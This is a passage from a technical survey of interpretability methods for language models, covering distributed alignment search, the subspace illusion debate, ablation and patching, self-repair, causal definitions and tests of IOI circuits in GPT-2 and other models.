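*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds subspaces by gradient descent. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the model might follow. For the IOI task, it could determine whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and then output the name in the other position. If a subspace with basis U holds this position, exchanging it between two prompts should change the answer accordingly. With x as the activation on the original prompt and x′ as the activation on the counterfactual,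 the exchange is

x_new = x + UUᵀ(x′ − x)

This exchange is the mean-preserving projection with x′ in place of the mean. Suppose the original prompt begins "When Mary and John", the counterfactual begins "When John and Mary", and John gives the drink in both. After the exchange, the model should act as if the repeated name had come first and answer "John".

DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts U to make the predicted answers more probable. As Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write it, the search minimises

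L = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | prompt, x_new)

where c is the answer the algorithm gives after the exchange and N is the number of examples. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. The researcher has to set the size of the subspace in advance, but a later version, Boundless DAS, learns the size as well. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the language model Alpaca.

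Even a perfect score does not establish what the subspace represents. The original study found a perfect alignment for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal", but the subspace turned out to consist of smaller representations of which words were present.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

A patch along a direction v can change the answer only if the two prompts' activations differ along v and later components respond to a change along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Let p be a direction that tracks the feature but that no later component reads. Let q be a direction that later components would respond to, but along which activations don't normally vary. Both have length one, and they are at right angles. Combine them into

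v = (p + q)/√2

and take an activation m + a·p, where m is the mean and a depends on the feature. The activation's deviation from the mean has a coordinate of a/√2 along v. Projecting v out around the mean therefore gives

m + a·p − (a/√2)v = m + (a/2)p − (a/2)q

The activation now has a part along q that depends on the feature. Later components read q, so the output changes, although the feature had no influence through this activation before the intervention. Patching in an activation with the value a′ has a similar result:

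m + ((a + a′)/2)p + ((a′ − a)/2)q

If a is 1 on one kind of prompt and −1 on the other, a patch between them moves the coordinate along q by 1, and projection moves it by ½, so projection ablation can produce the same error as patching. Preserving the mean doesn't help, because bringing the coordinate along v to an ordinary value still moves the coordinate along q outside its usual range. With v = (p − q)/√2, projection would move the coordinate along q the other way, so removing an unused direction can also improve the answers.

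Projecting out both p and q leaves m and doesn't change the output, which is the correct result. Projecting out a line can therefore change the output more than projecting out a plane that contains it.

Makelov and colleagues use a network that copies its input x to illustrate the problem. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit is p, the second is q, and the third carries the signal. The table shows the effects, for an input of 1, of replacing values with those from an input of 5 and of projecting to zero.

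| Intervention | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Patch h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Project out h₃ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Project out v | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

Judged by the output alone, v and h₃ are equally good candidates for the place where the network stores x.

MLPs are likely to contain such pairs of directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output matrix W_out maps 3,072 hidden activations to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. W_out therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, where changes in the activations don't affect the output. Activations there still vary with the MLP's input. W_out can also write almost any direction in the stream if the right hidden units become active. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect an illusory direction in most MLPs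 that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it, even if the MLP doesn't use the feature.

### Name order in GPT-2 small

The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small lies between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use it. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in its hidden activations at the last word, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions by patching between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

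They also split each direction into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that doesn't, and patched each part separately. The weights they used were W_out for the MLP and the query matrices of the three name movers for the residual stream.

| What they patched | Average share of logit difference lost | Prompts on which the model gave the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
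| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its ignored part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappeared when the ignored part of the direction was dropped, even though that part has no effect of its own. In the residual stream, dropping the ignored part made little difference. The two parts of the MLP direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the strongest effect in the derivation.

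The MLP's output also changed as the derivation predicts. It normally differed little between the two name orders along the direction the name movers respond to, but it differed strongly after the patch.

A one-dimensional search might have missed a larger representation in the MLP, so Makelov and colleagues repeated it with 100 dimensions. Patching this subspace removed 62% of the logit difference. They then split each of the 100 directions into its read and ignored parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by those parts. This removed only 17%, just as patching a plane has less effect than patching v in the toy network. In the residual stream, the same enlargement changed the share removed only from 190% to 200%.

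They also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output was as large as the real one's. When they added the change caused by patching this direction to the real MLP's output, the logit difference fell even more than with the original direction. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch can depend on where an MLP is in the model rather than on what it computes.

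### Facts in GPT-2 XL

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual recall. They trained a separate direction in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The pairs covered eight relations. Patching these directions often changed the model's answer to the one for the other fact. Patching only the read part, or the MLP's entire hidden activation, had almost no such effect.

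A second experiment used an intervention much closer to projection ablation. ROME is a method that edits a fact by adding a matrix of rank one to W_out. Makelov and colleagues approximated its edits with

x_new = x − (vᵀx)v

This is projection to zero, except that v may have any length. In layers 20 to 35, the intervention closely matched ROME, including in how much it raised the probability of the new answer. The score for this rise runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (certainty). Removing the part of v that W_out ignores brought every score below 0.001.

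This may explain why ROME can change a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. Activating an unused pathway may be acceptable to someone who only wants to change the answer, but it is a mistake to conclude from a successful edit that the fact was stored in that layer.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and dispute much of the evidence.

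Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h₃ is a reasonable place to find the signal. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that later weights ignore, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part they read, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5 along the whole direction but only 1.8 along the read part, so h₃ would also count as illusory. Wu and colleagues give a general reason for this. Inputs make activations vary along some directions, and later weights ignore others, but nothing in training forces these two sets to be at right angles. A real representation will therefore usually have a part that later weights ignore.

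The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the read part to length one. Rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, removes the loss, because patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger. But the rescaled test still can't distinguish h₃ from v, because the output weights read only one combination of the hidden units, so both directions have the same read part after rescaling. The counterexample therefore supports Wu and colleagues' broader point, though not in the way they calculate it. Makelov and colleagues also note that one can rotate the toy network's hidden layer so that v takes the role of h₃, and they call the distinction artificial in this example.

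Wu and colleagues also argue that the search in GPT-2 small failed. The MLP direction changed the answer on 4.2% of prompts, while GPT-2 small solves about 91.6% of them, and they routinely see much higher scores in their own work. They distrust the share of logit difference lost as a measure because it can be large when the model's output barely changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 in a choice between two names, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In their own experiment, DAS scored 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They interpret this as DAS correctly finding the signal in the residual stream and not in the MLP.

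However, GPT-2 small starts with an average logit difference of about 3.3, so losing 46.7% is a shift of roughly 1.5 logits, far more than in their example. Makelov and colleagues also note that several heads write the position signal, so one shouldn't expect a single component to reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. Directions trained on individual heads in layer 8 all scored about 0%, including those for the layer's two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10. Yet when they searched over all the heads together, leaving out either of these two lowered the score most. A low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a component has no influence.

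Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This test can confirm only the algorithm "return the other prompt's answer", and many directions could probably do that without representing anything about landmarks or cities. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many facts and test on others. Their objection doesn't apply to the IOI directions, which worked on new names and templates.

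The two groups agree on more than the title of the reply suggests. They obtained nearly the same accuracies, and neither thinks that GPT-2 small normally uses the layer 8 MLP to pass on name order. They disagree on the factual question of whether a search counts as successful if it finds a direction that greatly reduces the logit difference but changes few answers. Two case studies also can't settle the factual question of how often such directions appear when researchers train and test DAS on varied data.

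The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion", though here both accept the mathematics. Makelov and colleagues use the word because the patch works through a pathway that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues would call the pathway a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. Another possible reading is that the MLP always contains two signals, along p + q and p − q, whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the patch has the same effect with random weights and nearly every idle MLP between a writer and a reader would need such a cancellation. The choice of word matters little for locating computation, because the MLP doesn't pass on name order in an ordinary run and so doesn't belong in an account of how the model normally answers.

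### Checking a subspace

Splitting a direction into read and ignored parts works best for an MLP's hidden activations, because they can affect the model only through W_out. Many components read from the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that all later components ignore, so they used the name movers' queries as a substitute. These queries read a 192-dimensional subspace that contained 91% of the trained direction's length, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

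They also checked which components write and read the direction in the residual stream. S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose output along it depended on name order. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, which they had calculated without training on the model's answers. This is better evidence than a successful patch alone, because it connects the direction to components that write and read the signal in the original run. It is also a reason to search in the residual stream, since everything earlier layers write at a position has to pass through it.

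Comparing the direction with the whole component takes only one more patch. An effect of 46.7% for one direction and −8% for the component that contains it is a clear warning, but it doesn't prove an error, because a component can contain signals that really do cancel each other. In the model as a whole, for example, heads 10.7 and 11.10 partly cancel the name movers.

Testing on held-out inputs detects overfitting. When Makelov and colleagues trained directions on sentences with only two names, the directions worked much better on those sentences than on new ones. But the illusory MLP direction also worked on held-out sentences, because p and q have the same roles there. Comparing it with random subspaces is unlikely to expose the illusion either, since a random direction rarely combines p and q in the right proportion. A better control is to run the same search where there is nothing to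 find, as in the MLP with random weights.

One can also check whether the edited activations resemble natural ones. Grant and colleagues show that a patch can easily fail this check, even when both activations it combines are natural. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. With enough patches, some results will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the patched coordinates.

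Grant and colleagues then compared natural and edited activations for three methods: patching along a difference of means, reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. They measured how far one set of activations would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, the distance between natural and edited activations was larger than the distance between sets of natural activations. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because a change along directions that later layers ignore doesn't undermine claims about the output. In the toy network, even patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), although h₁ and h₃ are always equal in a normal run. This mismatch doesn't matter because no later weights use h₁, but the change along q does matter because later weights respond to it.

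An unnatural activation can also activate a pathway that leaves the tested answer unchanged but alters behaviour in other contexts, which the experiment doesn't measure. To reduce both risks, Grant and colleagues add a training term that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this term made the activations from Boundless DAS more natural without lowering its accuracy.

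### What a non-linear map can fit

DAS and projection ablation both assume that a feature occupies a linear subspace. Some features may not, so one could let DAS apply a nonlinear map to the activations before the exchange and invert it afterwards. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm, which makes the test meaningless. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can rearrange the activations to fit whatever the algorithm requires.

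In practice, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The maps also fitted the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either. In an experiment from the original DAS study, the first layer was easier to align with the algorithm being tested than later layers were, but this difference vanished with more powerful maps.

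The result shows how much a high score depends on the restriction to linear maps, but it doesn't invalidate linear DAS. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. A linear map may miss a feature that the model encodes non-linearly, while a flexible one may do the computation itself. In their experiments, though, simpler maps could reach a perfect score as training progressed, so comparing trained and untrained models at a fixed map complexity could still be informative. This control seems worth using for linear maps too, because the random-weight MLP result in GPT-2 small shows that even a single direction can produce a misleading effect.

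### Removing too little or too much

A single projection can both leave the targeted information in place and damage information that the researcher meant to keep. Suppose two features, z and n, are each 1 or −1 and agree on 80% of prompts, and the activation is (z, n). A researcher who wants to remove z calculates the difference of means. The average activation is (1, 0.6) when z = 1 and (−1, −0.6) when z = −1, so the direction to remove is (1, 0.6). The projection leaves

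((n − 0.6z)/1.36) · (−0.6, 1)

The only number that still varies is n − 0.6z, which takes four values.

| z | n | Share of prompts | n − 0.6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 10% | −1.6 |
| −1 | 1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | −0.4 |

The average is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0 for z = 1, and it is also 0 for z = −1. By the result behind LEACE, no linear predictor of z can now have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. But each of the four values occurs with only one value of z, so a later MLP could recover z perfectly. So if the model's behaviour doesn't change, the model may still be using z.

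The projection also damages n. The second entry of the activation was equal to n before the projection, so when both features are 1, it drops from 1 to 0.4/1.36, or about 0.29. A component that reads only this entry loses about 70% of its signal on the four fifths of prompts where the features agree. The model's accuracy may then fall even if the model never used z.

Using LEACE instead doesn't solve the problem here, because it leaves (0, n − 0.6z), where z is still recoverable and n is still distorted. Choosing prompts on which z and n are independent works better. The difference of means then points along (1, 0), so projecting it out removes z and leaves n intact.

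In a real model, the researcher may not know which features correlate with the target, or may be unable to separate them in natural text. Giving the deleted labels back to the model, as Elazar and colleagues did, can show whether losing them explains the damage. The researcher can also train a non-linear probe on the edited activations to look for information that survived.

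## What the interventions establish about necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often sum up an ablation or patching experiment by calling a component necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Each word can refer to two different claims, and redundancy affects the four claims differently. One experiment can correctly show that a head is unnecessary, and another can correctly show that the same head is sufficient.

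### Four claims

Let F be the average of a metric, such as the logit difference, over a dataset, and let S be the set of one or more components being studied.

- S is **necessary in the intact model** if replacing its output lowers F while the rest of the model is free to react. Ablation and noising test this.
- S is **necessary once named backups are disabled** if replacing its output lowers F after the researcher has frozen or removed a stated list of other components.
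- S is **sufficient to shift the output within the full model** if putting its original value into a counterfactual run raises F. Denoising tests this.
- S is **sufficient as an isolated circuit** if F stays close to its original value when the researcher ablates everything outside S.

In the toy model used to explain self-repair, heads A and B write 2 and 1, and head C makes up 70% of any shortfall. The original output is 3. With a counterfactual input of 0, every head writes 0, so the output is 0.

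| Test | Head A | Head C |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from zeroing the head | 0.6 | 0 |
| Loss from zeroing the head with the other one disabled | 2 | 1.4 |
| Output of the counterfactual run with the head restored | 0.6 | 0 |
| Output with all other heads zeroed | 2 | 2.1 |

Restoring A in the counterfactual run raises the signal to 2. C still reads an input of 0, so it writes 0.7 × (0 − 2) = −1.4, and the output is only 0.6. If we freeze C at 0, the output is 2. Self-repair can therefore hide a component's effect under denoising as well as under ablation. In the last row, C alone reproduces 70% of the original output, although it writes nothing in the original run.

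All four claims are relative to a dataset, a metric and a replacement value. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates how much the metric matters. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list and found a layer 3 feature that promotes the next number. The feature seemed to have no inputs, because their search kept only components that affected the final logits. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the metric and found features for single numbers, which feed features for lists of numbers, which in turn feed features for increasing sequences.

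The answer can thus depend on a feature, and the feature on a component, without the answer depending on the component. Mueller compares this to a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. Researchers who trace a circuit backwards one connection at a time can't assume that the first component in the chain affects the last.

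### OR gates, AND gates and majority votes

Suppose A and B are both 1 in the original run and both 0 in the counterfactual run. A later component combines them, and we patch A alone.

| Rule | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect | 1 OR 0 = 1, answer restored |
| A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, answer lost | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect |
| Majority of five, including A | 4 of 5 votes, no effect | 1 of 5 votes, no effect |

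Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to explain why noising and denoising can give different results. Noising misses the inputs to an OR gate because either one is enough, and denoising misses the inputs to an AND gate because both are needed.

Their example of an AND gate is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the counterfactual prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves the wrong word where "Peace" should be.

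Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. The comparison is loose, because restoring one input to a true OR gate restores the whole answer, whereas restoring A in the toy model gives 0.6 out of 3.

Patching in both directions, as they and Mueller recommend, covers both gates but not a majority vote among identical components. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use such a vote to explain a limit of their own measure, the average unexplained effect. With five voters, there are ten hypotheses that include exactly three, and each leaves nothing unexplained because those three decide the result whatever the others do. Including all five also leaves nothing unexplained, but researchers normally prefer the shorter list, so they would choose one of the ten and omit two voters that work just like the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that the measure tests sufficiency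 rather than completeness. They expect something similar when several correlated heuristics feed a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid.

It is unclear how often several components are each sufficient for the same effect at the same time. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model. Components' contributions usually add up, so each component has some measurable effect of its own.

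### From "removal had no effect" to "not used"

A researcher who ablates a head and sees no change needs several assumptions to conclude that the model doesn't use it. The experiments in earlier sections include counterexamples to almost all of these assumptions.

| Premise | A case in which it is false |
|---|---|
| The ablation removed the relevant information | Replacing one number with another preserves the signal that the word is a number |
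| The metric could register the loss | Accuracy stays the same while the right word becomes less probable |
| The effects did not cancel in the average | A route helps on half the prompts and harms on the other half |
| No other component made up for the loss | Without its three name movers, GPT-2 small lost only 5% of its logit difference |
| No other component was already enough | One input to an OR gate |
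| The dataset includes prompts on which the model needs the head | The fruit prompts described next |

An informal experiment from 2026 illustrates the last premise. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat received a list of four fruits, Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango, followed by "1 Peach 1 Orange 1 Grape and 1". The right continuation is "Mango". In the counterfactual prompt, the second part names Peach, Mango and Grape instead, so the right continuation is "Orange". The logit of "Mango" minus that of "Orange" was +9.35 on the original prompt and −10.72 on the counterfactual.

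Ablating all 16 attention heads in layer 12 left 92.6% of the logit difference on the original prompt. On the counterfactual prompt, the same ablation changed the logit difference from −10.72 to +0.08, leaving the logits for the two fruits nearly equal. Patching the layer's original attention output into the counterfactual run closed 79.9% of the gap between the two runs. The layer's attention was therefore necessary on the counterfactual prompt but not on the original one, and its original output was sufficient to shift the answer.

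The author's explanation is that the original run has several routes to the answer, and that corruption leaves only layer 12 carrying the right signal. But the counterfactual is an ordinary prompt with its own right answer. If every other route favoured "Orange", removing layer 12 would have left the logit difference strongly negative.

Copying could explain the result more simply. In the list of fruits, "Mango" comes after "Grape and", and the original prompt counts the fruits in the same order. A model that only copies would answer "Mango" on both prompts, which is right on the original and wrong on the counterfactual. Layer 12 may be needed only when copying fails. Shuffling the order of the counts in the prompts would test this. The experiment used a single pair of prompts, so it can't show how general the pattern is.

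Heads 4 and 9 in the layer also behaved somewhat like the inputs to an AND gate. Restoring either one alone closed 17.2% of the gap, and restoring both closed 74.8%. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can use the other's output, contrary to the author's suggestion. The interaction must arise in a later component that reads both.

### Removing a component together with its backups

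If one component hides the loss of another, removing both should cost more than the two separate losses combined:

Interaction = loss(S and T) − loss(S) − loss(T)

In the toy model, the interaction between A and C is 2 − 0.6 − 0 = 1.4, which equals the self-repair. For A and B it is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0, because their contributions add. Noising both inputs gives an interaction of 1 for an OR gate and −1 for an AND gate.

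A positive interaction is evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't distinguish a backup from a parallel copy. To tell them apart, we need to know what the second component writes in the original run. C is a backup because it writes nothing in that run, while the two inputs to the OR gate are parallel copies because both are active.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Testing only pairs would miss a majority vote among five heads, where the result changes only after three are removed.

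Mueller points out that backups are easier to find than parallel copies. Once researchers have found the main component, they can remove it and scan the model again, as Wang and colleagues did when they discovered the backup name movers. With parallel copies, neither component stands out, so researchers don't know which one to remove first. Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets of components as a compromise.

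Mueller also writes that simple ablation would find the main component but not its backup. This is true only if the backup doesn't fully restore the output. If it did, ablating the main component wouldn't change the output, so ablation would miss that component too.

A joint ablation supports a claim about the set of heads as a whole. If removing ten heads destroys the behaviour, only three of them may have mattered. Removing any ten heads may also do some damage, so a comparison with removing equally many heads from the same layers, as in Huang's experiments, helps show whether the effect is specific to the chosen set.

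### Does a pre-empted backup count as a cause?

Mueller classes backup heads as a case of what philosophers call pre-emption. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, even though Billy's rock would have broken it without her throw. If both rocks had hit at once and either would have been enough, philosophers would call it overdetermination.

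Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a definition that handles the two cases differently. An event X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. Both X = x and the outcome actually happen.
2. There is a set of other variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values, changing X prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

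If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Nothing we could hold fixed would make whether the bottle breaks depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits it anyway.

Condition 2 uses the same operation as freezing. In the toy model, let the outcome be an output above 1.5, and let each head be either intact or removed. Removing A leaves an output of 2.4 if C reacts, but 1 if we hold C's contribution at its actual value of 0, so A is a cause. Removing C leaves the output at 3 whatever else we hold fixed, so C is not a cause. The direct effect that path patching measures is therefore closer to Halpern's notion of a cause than the total effect is.

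Halpern's example of overdetermination is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started alone. Both happened, so if we remove one and hold the other at its actual value, the fire still burns. Under his definition, the lightning and match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. For parallel copies, this means we should attribute the behaviour to the pair and remove them together.

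These verdicts depend on which variables the description includes. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example that record whether the fire started from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both. If we hold the first two at their actual value of "no", the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning now counts as a cause in its own right, and so does the match. Halpern considers this a strength, because someone who adds such variables presumably cares how the fire started. In a neural network, though, it means the answer may change when a researcher divides heads into neurons or features. Halpern also says he knows of no way to prove a definition of causation right, only to show that it is useful. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) disputes where the Halpern-Pearl approach draws the line between preemption and overdetermination.

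On this account, a silent backup is therefore not a cause of the model's answer on a particular prompt. It may still help explain why the model is robust to damage, or how it behaves on other prompts. Real backups are less clear-cut than head C, since the backup name movers are sometimes active without any ablation.

### Testing a whole circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for checking their IOI circuit. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and let F(C) be the circuit's when all heads outside it are mean-ablated. M \ K is the model with the set K removed.

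**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The 87% score given earlier corresponds to a gap of 0.46.

This test of sufficiency does not fully isolate the circuit, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP in place. The model can't do the task without any MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are sufficient only in combination with components that nobody has explained.

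A circuit can also be faithful even if it leaves out half of the mechanism. Suppose two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, run in parallel and feed an OR gate. Either one alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion.

**Completeness** requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. In the example, if K is all of C₁, removing it empties the proposed circuit, but the full model still solves the task with C₂. The difference is therefore large, which shows that the proposed circuit omits C₂.

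The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so Wang and colleagues tested random sets, whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and sets from a greedy search for the largest gap. Removing the random sets or whole classes from both the circuit and the model left small gaps between the two. The greedy search found sets that left gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference in favor of the right name. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

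**Minimality** requires every head v in the circuit to matter in some context. For each v, there should be a set K of heads for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. This test can detect the effect of a redundant head because K can include the heads that would otherwise hide it. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold is low, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

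A simpler circuit shows that a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. It left out the backup name movers and both heads that lower the right name's logit, yet its gap to the full model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. When the name movers are removed, the model's backups replace them, but the simpler circuit has no backups. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

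### From "patching restored the answer" to "this computes the answer"

A successful denoising patch invites the conclusion that the patched component computes the answer. Here, too, the inference can fail in several ways.

A component whose restoration recovers the answer may only pass on what earlier components computed. Restoring the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit also restores the contribution of the head before it, because the neuron's original value already depends on that head. Restoring the whole residual stream after the last layer always recovers the answer, even though only the logits remain to be computed.

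A narrow counterfactual can make one input to an AND gate look sufficient, because the rest of the model may still supply the other. For example, a circuit may need both "Nobel" and "Peace". If the counterfactual prompt is "Nobel" followed by a random word, restoring the activations from "Peace" completes the circuit, because "Nobel" is already there. If both words were random, restoring the same activations would have no effect.

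A patch may work through a pathway that is normally dormant, as in the subspace illusion. Even when it works through the normal pathway, it may transfer much more information than the researcher intended. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to these problems.

### Removal and recovery on the same heads

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) scored sets of heads on both removal and recovery. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of symbols, such as 50 Bs and 150 Cs or 150 Bs and 50 Cs, and measured the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful", neither of which is correct. The count effect is the change in this difference between the two counts.

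Removal = 1 − |effect left after ablation| / |original effect|

Recovery = 1 − |original effect − shift caused by the patch| / |original effect|

The patch replaces the heads' outputs with their average for the other count. If the original effect is 2, an ablation that leaves an effect of 0.5 scores 0.75 on removal. A patch that shifts the output by 1.6 scores 0.8 on recovery. A shift of 3 scores 0.5 because overshooting also counts as an error.

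Li and colleagues used both ablation and patching scores because each compensates for a weakness of the other. An ablation may remove the effect by disrupting the model in general. A patch may shift the output even if other components would have preserved the effect had the patched heads been removed.

Separate searches in four orderings of the symbols selected sets of between one and 12 heads. Ablating these sets removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect. When the Bs came first, a single head scored 0.906 on removal and 0.974 on recovery. When the Cs came first, 12 heads scored 0.655 and 0.759. About a third of the effect survived ablation of those 12 heads. Activity in the rest of the model could still change in response to the ablation, so the result can't show whether the surviving effect came from heads the search missed or from self-repair.

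Li and colleagues state that recovery within the full model doesn't prove that the selected heads form a sufficient subnetwork. Their patch supports the claim that these heads can shift the output, but not that they work as an isolated circuit. The heads that scored best also differed somewhat between the two scores. Compared with their sensitivity-only baseline, selecting on both raised recovery by 0.083 to 0.111 in three orderings but lowered removal by 0.018 to 0.049.

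The next experiment tested whether the heads mattered for a task with right answers. The model read sixteen reports and had to say whether more of them supported one state than another. For example, "the item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support "open". The reports used each state word equally often, so counting words didn't help. The model chose correctly between "yes" and "no" 77.2% of the time. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points after ablating eight heads chosen using only symbol sequences with "yes" and "no" as the answers, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. It fell by 15.2 points after ablating eight heads chosen using the reports themselves.

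The heads selected using symbols therefore affect a second task. But the answer in both tasks is "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may help produce those answers rather than evaluate the evidence. The first evaluation also lacks the confidence intervals that their own criterion requires. In a repeat with more varied reports, the drops were 4.9 to 8.6 points in GPT-2 and two Pythia models.

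### Moving a head's output to another prompt

If a head carries an instruction such as "add", copying its output into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times.

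For each model and prompt type, Quirke looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on that type more than on the others. Linear probes could read the prompt type from the selected heads. Quirke then ablated heads and restored their original outputs, either only in the prompt or only at the answer positions. Restoring a head at every position would repair all the damage, because that reproduces the original run. The test therefore adds evidence about at which positions the model needs the head, but not about what the head carries.

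Time arithmetic in Qwen looked promising. Zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other types of prompt. Restoring the output of the leading head, L0H0, repaired 82% of the damage when done in the prompt and 6% when done at the answer positions.

Quirke then moved L0H0's output from a prompt about adding times to a matched prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209 nats. It rose by 1.338 nats in a control where the source prompt asked for the same computation as the target, so the patch had evidently moved broad information about the prompt rather than the operation. This isn't very surprising, because a head in the first layer can read only the tokens and not the results of earlier computation.

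Quirke also used source prompts with the same answer but a different computation, to detect patches that merely make an answer more familiar. A further check patched prompts with their own activations to test whether the procedure itself did damage. Eight heads and head sets had passed the earlier tests and repaired the damage from within the prompt, but none showed a clean transfer. In some cases the patch had almost no effect, such as +0.001 for a head necessary for digits in Llama. In others, it lowered the source answer's log-probability, or the controls changed just as much.

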